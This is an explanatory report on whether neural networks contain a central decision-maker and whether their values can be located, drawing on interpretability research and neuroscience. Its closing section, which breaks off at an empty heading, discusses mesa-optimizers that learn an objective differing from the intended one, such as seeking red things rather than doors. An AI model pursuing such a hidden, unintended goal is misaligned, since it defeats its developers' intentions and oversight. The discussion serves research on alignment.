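# Whether neural networks with distributed representations contain a central decision-maker, and whether their values can be located

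## How a neural network spreads information across its parts

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and so are many programs that play games or recognise images. Training usually spreads what a network learns across many units and connections, so that no single part holds any one piece of it. This makes it hard to tell whether anything inside the network decides what it will do, as a chief executive does for a company, and whether its values are in a particular place where someone could find, read or change them.

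Whether a network has a central decision-maker and whether its values can be located are separate questions. A network might represent a value such as honesty in a way researchers can detect, yet have no single part that weighs honesty against other considerations and chooses an action. Or one part might choose the action using criteria spread across the rest of the network.

### Units, weights and training

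Each unit holds a number, its activation. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit with activation 1 sends an influence of 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 through a connection of weight 0.02. The receiving unit adds up all the influences on it and applies an activation function, a fixed rule that turns the sum into the unit's activation. With a step function and a threshold of 0.65, a sum of 0.7 gives an activation of 1 and a sum of 0.2 gives 0. Another common rule, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

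Units come in layers. Input units take in the data, output units carry the result, and hidden units lie in between. Two layers of 100 units each, with every possible connection between them, already have 10,000 weights, far too many to set by hand. A training algorithm sets them instead. It runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error. For a connection into an output unit, the classic "delta rule" makes the change equal to

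learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × activation of the sending unit.

Backpropagation extends the idea to hidden units by calculating how much each one contributed to the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input. Nobody writes the resulting program, and the AI company Anthropic notes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers understand a trained network's arithmetic exactly, but not why it produces the behaviour they see.

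A network's activations can be treated as coordinates. Two units with activations 0.2 and 0.7 give a point on a plane, and a thousand units give a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across many activations. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained networks to predict the next word of a sentence. In these networks, "boy" and "cat" produced points close to each other, somewhat further from "ball" and further still from verbs such as "runs". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks that start training from different random weights often divide up their activation spaces in similar ways, even though their individual units and weights look nothing alike.

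### The transformer and its running sum

Modern language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a list of numbers. This list starts the token's residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original list and the outputs of all the layers so far, with no computation of its own. Attention layers, which copy information from one token's stream to another's, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers, which work on each token's stream separately. A last step converts the final stream into a probability for every possible next token.

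The units inside an MLP layer are what researchers usually mean by the neurons of a language model. A neuron has input weights, which determine what makes it fire, and output weights, which determine what it does when it fires. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) put forward the conjecture that the input weights capture a pattern in the preceding text and the output weights capture which tokens tend to follow it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of the whole layer as

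$$\mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the stream at one token, $\mathbf{k}_i$ is the list of input weights of neuron $i$, and $f$ is the activation function. The vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a list of numbers as long as the stream. It is the same on every input, and only the amount of it that the neuron adds varies. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives the formula for the gated design of Llama 3.2. In this design, a second weighted sum of the input multiplies the activation and can flip its sign, so one neuron can either add its vector or subtract it.

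Because the neuron only adds multiples of one vector, researchers can work out which words that vector makes more likely. One vector in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, makes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers" more likely. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for common themes in such lists. The students matched 37% of the top words in GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Researchers still dispute how readable single neurons are, though *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found them a better basis for analysis than many had assumed.

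The residual stream has too few dimensions to give each neuron its own. It has a few hundred in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, so the neurons' outputs have to share those dimensions.

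### Localist and distributed representation

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the standard definitions. In a localist scheme, which the paper calls "local", each unit represents one thing. In a distributed scheme, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

Whether a representation counts as distributed depends on which items it represents. A network whose input units stand for "has hooves", "swims" and "has fangs" is localist for those features, since each has its own unit, but distributed for whole animals, since a horse is a pattern over all the units. Representations in hidden units tend to be more thoroughly distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. It developed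 one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for vowels and another for consonants, rather than a separate unit for each.

A conventional computer keeps each item at an address. In the networks that Hinton and colleagues describe, an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere, but the network's weights can recreate it. Each weight helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to the spot where one memory is. To add a memory, training changes a very large number of weights very slightly. These changes all help to recreate the new pattern. Their effects on unrelated patterns mostly cancel out, but their effects on similar patterns do not. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will therefore also shift its output for gorillas, whose pattern overlaps.

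A network with distributed representations can still have parts that do different jobs. Hinton and colleagues expected distributed patterns to occur inside specialised modules, such as one for mental images and another for sentence structure. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

The philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for what the many uses of "distributed" have in common. His answer, already in the dissertation *Distributed Representation* (1989), was superposed storage, in which the same resources carry several contents at once. For example, the memory model in McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (1985) stores the traces of separate events in the same connection strengths. Superposed storage comes in degrees, since two items may share all of their units or only some. LibreTexts'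 *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts that van Gelder also considered another definition, in which a distributed representation is merely extended, meaning that it uses many units for one item. This definition is too weak because it also covers pictures and the mental images in theories that have nothing to do with neural networks.

People who study today's language models use "superposition" more narrowly, to mean storing more features than there are units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a text is in French. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, warns against confusing superposition with composition. If a network has one unit for red and one for circle, a red circle activates both, so its representation is distributed in one familiar sense. But red and circle each still have their own unit, which they would not under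 superposition.

### Three features in two units

A small example shows how superposition is possible at all. Suppose that a network has two units and needs to store three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

$$\mathbf{a}=(1,\;0),\qquad \mathbf{b}=\left(-\tfrac12,\;\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \mathbf{c}=\left(-\tfrac12,\;-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

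The network stores the active features by adding their arrows. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's arrow, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. If only A is active, the two units hold (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, but the readings for B and C are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, when they should be 0. This error is called interference. ReLU removes it here by setting negative readings to zero.

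| Active features | Activations of the two units | Readings for A, B, C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and it recovers none of them. This method is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

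*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. The researchers trained small networks to compress a list of features into a smaller number of units and then reconstruct it. When a network had two units for five features that were always active, it kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it fit in more of them by letting their directions overlap. Three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions are best arranged as a triangle, and larger networks produced pentagons and tetrahedrons. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this geometry carries over to real models.

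The weights also share space. In the triangle, the effective weight from each feature to itself is 1, and the effective weight from each feature to each of the others is −0.5 instead of the ideal 0. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such by-products interference weights. The connections are real but essentially noise. In the paper's preliminary experiments, the useful weights matched across two networks with different random starts, but the interference weights differed.

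### What "located" can mean

Cognitive scientists often explain a system's mental abilities by positing representations "localized somewhere within that cognitive system" (Martínez 2025, *Mental Representation*). For a neural network, "localized" could mean at least three things, and a value might be localized in one of these senses but not the others.

A neural network can represent an item in a few physical units. For example, removing the output unit for "horse" from a localist network leaves the network unable to answer "horse".

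A feature can also lie along a direction that involves many units. Feature B in the triangle has no unit of its own, but it has a definite direction, and anyone who knows that direction can measure B or increase it. In the residual stream, looking for directions may be the only sensible way to locate a feature, because the individual slots are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has different numbers in every slot.

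An item can have a discrete causal role without being confined to a few units. The memories that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart describe have no units of their own, but the network can gain one while keeping the others, and can recall one while the others stay inactive. An item is functionally discrete if it can be added, removed, activated or deactivated in this way without changing the rest. Showing that no unit stands for honesty therefore rules out only that honesty is located in a few units, and it could still be functionally discrete.

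### Tools for looking inside

Researchers have several tools for finding such things, each with weaknesses of its own.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's activations.

Ablation means switching a component off to see what changes. LibreTexts describes how Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network on a logic problem and then disabled its 16 hidden units one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the deeper and more specific the damage. Researchers can also ablate a direction. In the triangle, removing everything that lies along B's direction brings the reading for B to zero and lowers the reading for A from 1 to 0.75.

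Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. If a model answers "Paris" to one question and "Rome" to another, a researcher can copy activations from the second run into the first, one component at a time, and see which ones change the answer to "Rome".

Steering means adding a direction to a network's activations while it runs, to shift its behaviour. Geva and colleagues did something similar when they increased the contribution of just ten neuron vectors in GPT-2, which cut the toxicity of its text by almost half.

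Unlike steering, editing changes the network itself. It modifies selected weights or neurons to try to alter one fact or trait without affecting anything else.

### Values, preferences and value estimates

In this report, a network's values are the things it treats as worth pursuing or protecting across many situations. The word "value" also has technical uses that have little to do with caring about anything. For example, the "value vectors" of Geva and colleagues are the fixed vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream, named after the values that memory systems store under keys.

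A preference is narrower than a value because it concerns only which of two options the system would take. A chatbot that prefers a short answer to a long one might value brevity, the reader's time, or low running costs, and that one choice is consistent with all three. To tell these values apart, one has to look at many choices, including some where valuing brevity and valuing the reader's time would lead to different answers.

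A value estimate is an internal prediction of how well things are going or will go. For example, a chess program might estimate its chance of winning at 70%. Given two moves, it picks the one that leads to the higher estimate. After a blunder the estimate may fall to 20%, but the program's goal is still to win.

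## What would count as an executive

An executive is a part or process that selects among competing courses of action for the whole system. Any system that chooses has a decision rule, the function that turns the considerations in the system into a choice. A system can have a decision rule without an executive. In a market, for example, the price of wheat depends on supply and demand in a regular way, though nobody sets it.

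Most research on what an executive might be concerns human and animal brains. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed several arrangements that might count as one, and each requires a different test.

### Four candidates

A dedicated control module would regulate other parts without doing their work, as an air traffic controller directs planes without flying any. Destroying it should impair control across many kinds of task but leave the individual skills intact. A person who had lost it might still be able to read words and name colours but be unable to follow an instruction to do one and ignore the other.

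A shared channel would be a place that every consideration must pass through to affect what the system does. The workspace researchers have found in the language model Claude is a possible example. The test is to block the channel and see whether considerations of every kind lose their influence. If some still affect the choice, there is another route. Even a channel that passes this test might not be an executive, because it could carry considerations without choosing between them.

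A common scale would measure the worth of very different options in the same units. Trade-offs should then be consistent. If an apple is worth two figs and a fig is worth three nuts, an apple should be worth six nuts. Artificially raising the signal for any option's worth should also make the system choose that option more often.

The remaining candidate is competition with no controller. Many parts favour different actions and excite or inhibit one another until one action wins. If a system chooses this way, a model containing only these local interactions should predict its choices. Losing any one part should usually make the choices somewhat worse, but the system should still be able to choose. *Grounding cognition* applies the word "decision" even to bacteria, which select between alternatives by measuring conditions inside and outside the cell and have no single mechanism in charge.

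A system could fit several of these descriptions at once. For instance, the competing parts might express their support on a common scale while a control module favours some parts over others. A network that plans ahead, as some trained networks do, could use any of the four arrangements to pick a plan.

### A choice that no component makes

Suppose that a network answers a question with "yes" or "no", and that four components affect the answer. Each adds a number to the log-odds of "yes", which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Log-odds of zero mean even chances, and positive log-odds favour "yes". Components A and B contribute +1.5 and +0.8, while C and D contribute −0.6 and −1.1. This gives

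$$1.5+0.8-0.6-1.1=0.6,\qquad p(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.6}}\approx 0.65$$

The network gives the likelier answer, "yes". Removing one component at a time has these effects:

| Component removed | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.6 | 0.65 | Yes |
| A | −0.9 | 0.29 | No |
| B | −0.2 | 0.45 | No |
| C | +1.2 | 0.77 | Yes |
| D | +1.7 | 0.85 | Yes |

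Neither A nor B selects the answer, although a researcher who removed only one of them would see the answer flip and might conclude that it makes the decision. Each component adds its number regardless of what the others add, and whether removing it flips the answer depends on the sum of the others. If D had been absent from the start, the total would have been +1.7, and the network would still have answered "yes" after losing either A or B.

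The output step, which adds up the four numbers and converts the total into a probability, is an executive only in a trivial sense. Everything passes through it, the network cannot answer without it, and it computes the last part of the decision rule. But it does the same sum every time and has no influence on how much each component contributes. Every transformer ends with such a step, so if that were enough, every language model would have an executive by design, and we would know this without examining the model's internals.

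Suppose a fifth component responds to an instruction to be cautious by halving every positive contribution. A and B then add only 0.75 and 0.4, the total falls to −0.55, and the answer becomes "no". The fifth component changes how much the other components' reasons count without adding a reason for or against "yes", and it could do this for many different questions. That makes it much closer to what psychologists meant by an executive.

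### The central executive and the regress

In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a model of working memory, the system that holds the information a person is currently using. In their model, a "central executive" directed temporary stores. Donald Norman and Tim Shallice described a similar supervisory system in 1986. In their account, well-learned routines such as making tea compete with one another and normally need no supervision. When a task is new, or when habit would lead to the wrong action, the supervisory system strengthens some routines and weakens others.

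Neither model explained how the part in charge does its job. Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett (2021) set out the standard objection in *A new era for executive function research*. If something inside people controls their actions, then how it does so also needs explaining, and putting another controller inside it only starts an infinite series of controllers. Critics therefore called the central executive a homunculus, a little man in the head.

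The objection is that an inner decider with all the abilities of a whole person explains nothing. A brain could still have a specialised control region, provided that the region does something simpler than the person does and its parts do something simpler still, down to cells that merely fire or stay silent. In 2000 the psychologists Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver urged their colleagues to "let a hundred idiots flourish", by which they meant breaking up the executive into simpler parts in this way.

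*A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control* replaces the central executive with three parts: a memory for the current task, a collection of learned rules, and an engine that carries them out. When several rules match what is in working memory, the engine applies the strongest. The engine is an executive only in a trivial sense, because what the person does depends mostly on the rules and on how strong each one has become.

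### A gate made of simple parts

*Banishing the Homunculus* (Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, 2006) gives a more detailed proposal, a computer model of working memory, and illustrates it with a laboratory task called 1-2-AX. Digits and letters appear one at a time. If the last digit was a 1, the person has to press the right-hand key whenever an A is followed by an X. If the last digit was a 2, they press it whenever a B is followed by a Y. They press the left-hand key for anything else, and distractors such as C may appear at any point.

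To do the task, a person must quickly store each relevant item as it appears and keep the digit in memory while the letters change. A gate makes both possible. When it is open, new information replaces what is in memory, and when it is closed, the contents are protected. A single gate for all of memory would not be enough, because storing the A would erase the 1.

In the model, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds the items. It consists of "stripes", small groups of neurons that are fairly isolated from one another, so one can change while its neighbour keeps its contents. The neurons within a stripe excite one another and can stay active after the stimulus has gone. Hazy and colleagues estimate that a human brain may have as many as 20,000 stripes.

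The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, operate the gates. One of these structures normally inhibits the thalamus, which would otherwise help to excite the prefrontal cortex. When "Go" neurons in another part of the basal ganglia fire, they inhibit the inhibitor. This frees the thalamus to excite a particular stripe, which then stores whatever is coming in. "NoGo" neurons have the opposite effect and keep the gate shut. A successful sequence runs as follows:

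| Stimulus | What happens | Items in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go neurons open the gate to one stripe | 1 |
| C | No gate opens, and the activity caused by the C fades | 1 |
| A | Go neurons open the gate to a different stripe | 1, A |
| X | The X, together with the stored items, triggers the right-hand key press | 1, A |

The model learned the task purely by trial and error. If the programmers had specified which items to store, they would have been doing the little man's work themselves. The learning depends on the chemical dopamine. A burst of dopamine after a success makes the Go neurons more likely to fire in similar circumstances, and a dip after a failure strengthens the NoGo neurons. Storing the 1 brings no reward until the A and X arrive, but dopamine neurons gradually start to fire at stimuli that predict a reward, instead of at the reward itself. The burst then comes when the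 1 appears, in time to reinforce storing it.

Some of its predictions have held up. Parkinson's disease lowers dopamine, so the model implies that patients should learn less well from success than from failure. Patients off their medication did learn more from bad outcomes, while those on medication learned more from good ones. The evidence from brain imaging is less clear. In *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* (2025), closing the gate mainly involved the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. The model does not predict basal ganglia activity at that point, and the evidence for such activity was mixed. None of the analyses found much prefrontal activity, which is harder to reconcile with a model that stores the items there.

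The model answers the regress objection because each Go neuron only helps to open one gate. According to *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, the same basic operations select both movements and memories. Hazy and colleagues think control emerges when the stored items influence processing elsewhere in the brain, and they do not regard any part of the model as a separate executive. But specialised circuits do the storing and gating, so one can accept the model and still believe that some parts of the brain are much more important for control than others.

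### Control with no centre

In a 2017 review, Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden questioned the assumption that the brain has separate parts for control and for the processes being controlled. They suggested that the same neurons might do both, with control emerging from simple rules for how they interact, as in groups of social animals, especially insect colonies.

A honeybee swarm looking for a new home sends out scouts, which dance to advertise the sites they have visited. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Honeybee Democracy* (2012) describes how the biologist Thomas Seeley marked scouts pink or yellow according to which of two nest-boxes they had visited. When scouts butted a dancer, it was almost always one marked with the other color. Once a site has a small lead, its supporters disrupt more of the rival dances and the lead grows. No bee has to count the dances for this to work, and the swarm tends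 to settle on the better site even if scouts find the poorer one first.

Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants* describes how harvester ants in the south-western United States regulate their foraging. The ants get their water from seeds but lose water while searching for them. A forager stays in the nest until it has met enough ants coming back with food. When seeds are easy to find, ants return sooner, so these meetings become more frequent and more foragers go out. The colony adjusts its effort to the food supply although no ant knows how much food there is.

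Insect colonies show that distributed control can work, but they only partly resemble brains. Groups of neurons commonly build up activity in favour of different options while inhibiting one another, until one group crosses a threshold. Goldberg and Bloch looked for similar inhibitory signals in social insects and found good evidence only in honeybees and Pharaoh's ants. Of these, only the honeybees' signal sometimes suppresses a rival option. The scarcity of examples may reflect a lack of research rather than a real difference.

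Zink and colleagues apply the idea to the human brain. Damage to the prefrontal cortex only sometimes impairs control, and neither the size nor the location of the injury reliably predicts the resulting problems. Researchers have also linked the same region to several kinds of control, and the same kind of control to several regions. These findings count against a single control module in a fixed location. They are weaker evidence against any specialisation, since a few specialised regions that can partly substitute for one another could produce the same pattern.

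Zink and colleagues concede that direct evidence for distributed control in the brain is scarce. They also concede that brain networks contain hubs, regions with unusually many connections, which can exert some control over less connected ones. If so, the disagreement is largely about degree. *Neural dynamics of cognitive control* (Zhou, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) discusses a mathematical approach that treats control as a matter of degree. It uses the brain's wiring to calculate a score for how effectively each region could push the whole brain towards a particular pattern of activity.

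### Evidence for specialised control regions

The neuroscientists Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen published the best-known theory of prefrontal specialisation in 2001. They proposed that the prefrontal cortex keeps the current goal active and sends out signals that favour whatever serves it. If the goal is to name the colour of a word's ink, these signals strengthen colour processing against the stronger habit of reading the word. On this theory, the prefrontal cortex works much like the cautious fifth component in the yes-or-no example.

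Brain imaging supports some specialisation of this kind. Badre's *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control* describes an experiment by Fedorenko and colleagues (2013) that compared hard and easy versions of many tasks, some verbal and some spatial. The hard versions activated a consistent set of frontal and parietal areas in each participant, along with parts of the basal ganglia. Researchers call this set the multiple-demand system, and some take it to be a single controller for all difficult tasks.

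Later work split the single controller into at least two networks. Brain damage that affects one network makes activity less coordinated within it but not within the other. Nobody has clearly shown what each network does. Badre points out that the single-controller view has survived partly because it predicts no difference between types of control. A badly designed experiment will also find no difference, so such results do little to support the view.

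*Integrative frontal-parietal dynamics supporting cognitive control* used imaging data from two groups, of 24 and 25 people, to test whether the very front of the brain is the top of a hierarchy of control. That region is the obvious candidate because it is most active when people have to keep a future task in mind. Areas concerned with the present stimulus and areas concerned with future plans mostly excited others at their own level and suppressed those at different levels. The areas in between, which deal with the current context, excited areas at every level. The results therefore suggest that different kinds of control come together in this middle zone. It resembles a shared channel more than a central decision-maker, but researchers would have to block it to show that it works as a shared channel.

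*Neural basis of compositional control* (Chericoni, Fine and colleagues, 2026), a study of continuous choices, comes closest to finding a part that adjusts how much different goals count. Fifty healthy volunteers and 19 epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, used a joystick to chase fleeing targets worth different numbers of points. When two targets were on the screen, players spent roughly 40% of the time blending the two pursuits instead of committing to one. The model that best fitted this behaviour had a separate controller for each target and a "meta-controller" that set the blend.

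Neurons in the patients' anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, predicted major changes in the mix. Neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, tracked the current mix. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, reflected what the targets were worth. This division of labour is much more specialised than a swarm's, though Benjamin Hayden, a senior author on the study, also co-wrote the 2017 case for distributed control. But Chericoni and colleagues recorded the neurons without altering their activity, so the cingulate neurons might set the mix, or they might respond early to a change that begins elsewhere.

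### Removing and disrupting parts of the circuit

*Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex* (Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the medial prefrontal cortex is essential for cognitive control. The researchers destroyed this region in 10 rats and performed sham surgery on 8 others. The rats then learned to avoid a mild electric shock on a slowly rotating platform. The shock zone stayed fixed relative to the room, so the rats had to use landmarks in the room and ignore cues that turned with the platform. If the medial prefrontal cortex does the computation this task requires, the rats without it should have failed.

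The rats with damage learned as well as the others and still remembered the shock zone a day later. Park and colleagues then moved the zone to the opposite side. Both groups learned the new position on the first day, but the next day the rats with damage started off no better than they had the day before. All eight rats without damage had improved, compared with six of the ten with damage. The researchers also recorded from the hippocampus in three more rats with damage and three without. During memory tests for the original zone, neurons in both groups tended to represent the rat's position in the room when it was near the shock zone and its position on the platform when it was far away.

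Park and colleagues conclude that circuits outside the medial prefrontal cortex can perform the computations for this kind of control. The result is hard to reconcile with a module that every act of control depends on. It is weaker evidence against an executive, because the rats could still pick out the relevant landmarks but had trouble when two memories conflicted about which place to avoid, and settling such conflicts is a large part of an executive's role. The groups were also small, and the rats had at least a week after surgery in which other circuits could have begun to compensate.

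Temporary disruption leaves less time for compensation. Marche, Trudel and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, studied four macaques that chose between a left and a right option for juice. In one version of the task, one option was usually bad when the other was good, and they swapped from time to time. In the other version, the two options changed independently. After two unrewarded choices in a row, the monkeys switched 73% of the time in the first version and 53% in the second. They had apparently learned that a run of failures in the first version probably meant the options had swapped.

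Whole-brain scans linked the monkeys' choices to three regions. Around the time of the choice, activity in the dorsomedial frontal cortex and parts of the thalamus reflected both the worth of the options and the likelihood of a swap. The hippocampus tracked the likelihood of a swap continuously. Marche and colleagues then used ultrasound to disrupt each region briefly. Each time, the monkeys stopped relying on the likelihood of a swap and explored the options they were uncertain about, though the exact impairment depended on the region. Like components A and B, each region affected the choice, but that alone does not make any of them the decider. The different impairments suggest that the regions are specialised parts that produce the choice together.

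The most extensive recordings come from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), 12 laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task and recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre. Signals about the pattern appeared briefly in visual areas, then spread to regions of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity built up and reflected the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere.

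The pattern was more likely to appear on one side for long stretches, so the mice could also use their expectations. A companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), found signs of these expectations in at least 20% to 30% of brain regions, including early visual areas and motor areas. This suggests that the brain does not combine expectations with visual evidence in a single central place. Widespread signals about the choice itself are harder to interpret, because they could come from competition throughout the brain or from a single region that made the choice and sent it to the rest.

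### Whether brains compare options on one scale

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the common scale. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of different juices, and used the choices to work out the juices' relative value. If a monkey is equally willing to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, it values grape three times as much per drop. Some orbitofrontal neurons fired in proportion to value measured this way, regardless of which juice was offered or which side of the screen it appeared on.

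Such neurons could still have had no effect on the choice. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues therefore passed electric currents through the region. Weak currents shifted the monkeys' choices predictably, as if an offer had become more valuable. Strong currents made the choices more erratic, as expected if they disrupted the comparison. This is much better evidence for a common scale than recordings alone. But a common scale is not an executive, because something still has to turn the values into an action, and picking the larger of two values is no harder than counting votes.

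Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv took the opposite side in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). They argue that brain activity that tracks an option's value may represent something else correlated with value. They also doubt that choosing requires assigning values to options. An animal can learn directly what to do in each situation. For example, rewards can strengthen its tendency to reach for grape juice, so it does so without first working out what the juice is worth. Simple rules of thumb can likewise produce many human choices.

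The stimulation results count against this view but do not refute it, since a current that strengthened a learned tendency to take a particular juice would also shift choices towards it. Evidence from damage to the orbitofrontal cortex gives Hayden and Niv some support. Marche and colleagues note that macaques with such damage can still adjust when a good and a bad option swap places, as long as the nerve fibres beneath the region survive. At least some choices between rewards therefore don't require this region, although the brain may hold values in more than one place.

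Even if Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues are right, they have found value estimates rather than values. On Hayden and Niv's account, a monkey can consistently prefer grape juice to apple juice for years without any brain signal that represents how much it likes either one.

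## Planners and replaceable goals inside trained networks

Some AI researchers expect training to give neural networks a very different structure from the one Hayden and Niv propose for the brain. They think a network may learn to search through possible plans and score them against a separately stored objective. Such a network would have something close to an executive, and its goal would be in a particular place, where someone could perhaps replace it.

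### Search with a stored objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out this hypothesis. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

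Training is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that score well on a measure the programmers chose. If the resulting network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and call the objective it uses its mesa-objective. The programmers don't write the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever objective produces good results on the training examples. If programmers reward a network for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, the network might learn to search for doors or for red things, and its behaviour would look the same either way until it met a blue door.

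An observer could still infer an objective from the network's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective. Even a bottle cap trivially has one, because it behaves consistently, so consistent behaviour is weak evidence that a network stores an objective. They also warn that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it, so the hypothesis does not imply a homunculus.

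### Retargeting the search

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to use this structure in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would find the network's internal concept of what people want it to pursue, such as what the user intends, then find the search process and make that concept its target.

Suppose a delivery robot's network searches over three routes. The first would deliver 9 parcels and use 80% of the battery, the second 7 parcels and 50%, and the third 4 parcels and 20%. If the objective is to deliver parcels, the search picks the first route. If someone replaced that objective with saving battery, the same search would pick the third.

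Replacing the goal works only if the network's search is general enough to find good plans for the new one. The goal also has to be stored separately enough that researchers can change it without changing the rest of the network. And they have to be able to express the new goal in concepts they can identify in the network.

Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* disputed at length whether a trained network would have such a search. One argued that no network can consider every possible plan, so its skill must depend largely on which plans it comes up with. If it comes up with only ten, and all ten suit the old goal, a new way of choosing among them will not help much. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which speeds up its search with rules of thumb for judging whether a move is likely to win. Those rules would be useless if the goal were to have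 as many pawns as possible.

Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide wherever the destination is. People seem to have a search process that can take on new goals, since the same employee can build a prototype of an office one week and find housing for 13 people at two days' notice the next. Wentworth conceded that most people rarely use this ability and mostly act out of habit.

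The method also requires identifiable concepts. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* points out that a network might have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but that these could be very fuzzy. Wentworth thought the method too fragile to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

### Shard theory

Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory, also from 2022, gives a reason to doubt that there is a goal slot. They proposed that a person's values consist of many "shards", learned influences on behaviour that become active in particular circumstances. For example, a child who has enjoyed juice acquires a shard that favours the kinds of actions that led to juice. When the child later sees a juice pouch, this shard "bids" for plans that involve drinking juice, while other shards bid for other plans. Turner and Pope were writing about people,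 but many readers took the theory to apply to trained networks too.

According to shard theory, people make plans and their shards influence which plans they choose, so finding a planner in a network would not refute the theory. Finding a single objective that scored every plan in every situation would be much stronger evidence against it. If the theory is right, replacing one stored target would change only one influence among many. The theory is hard to test directly because it does not specify precisely which neurons make up a shard or how to recognise one.

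### A network that looks for cheese

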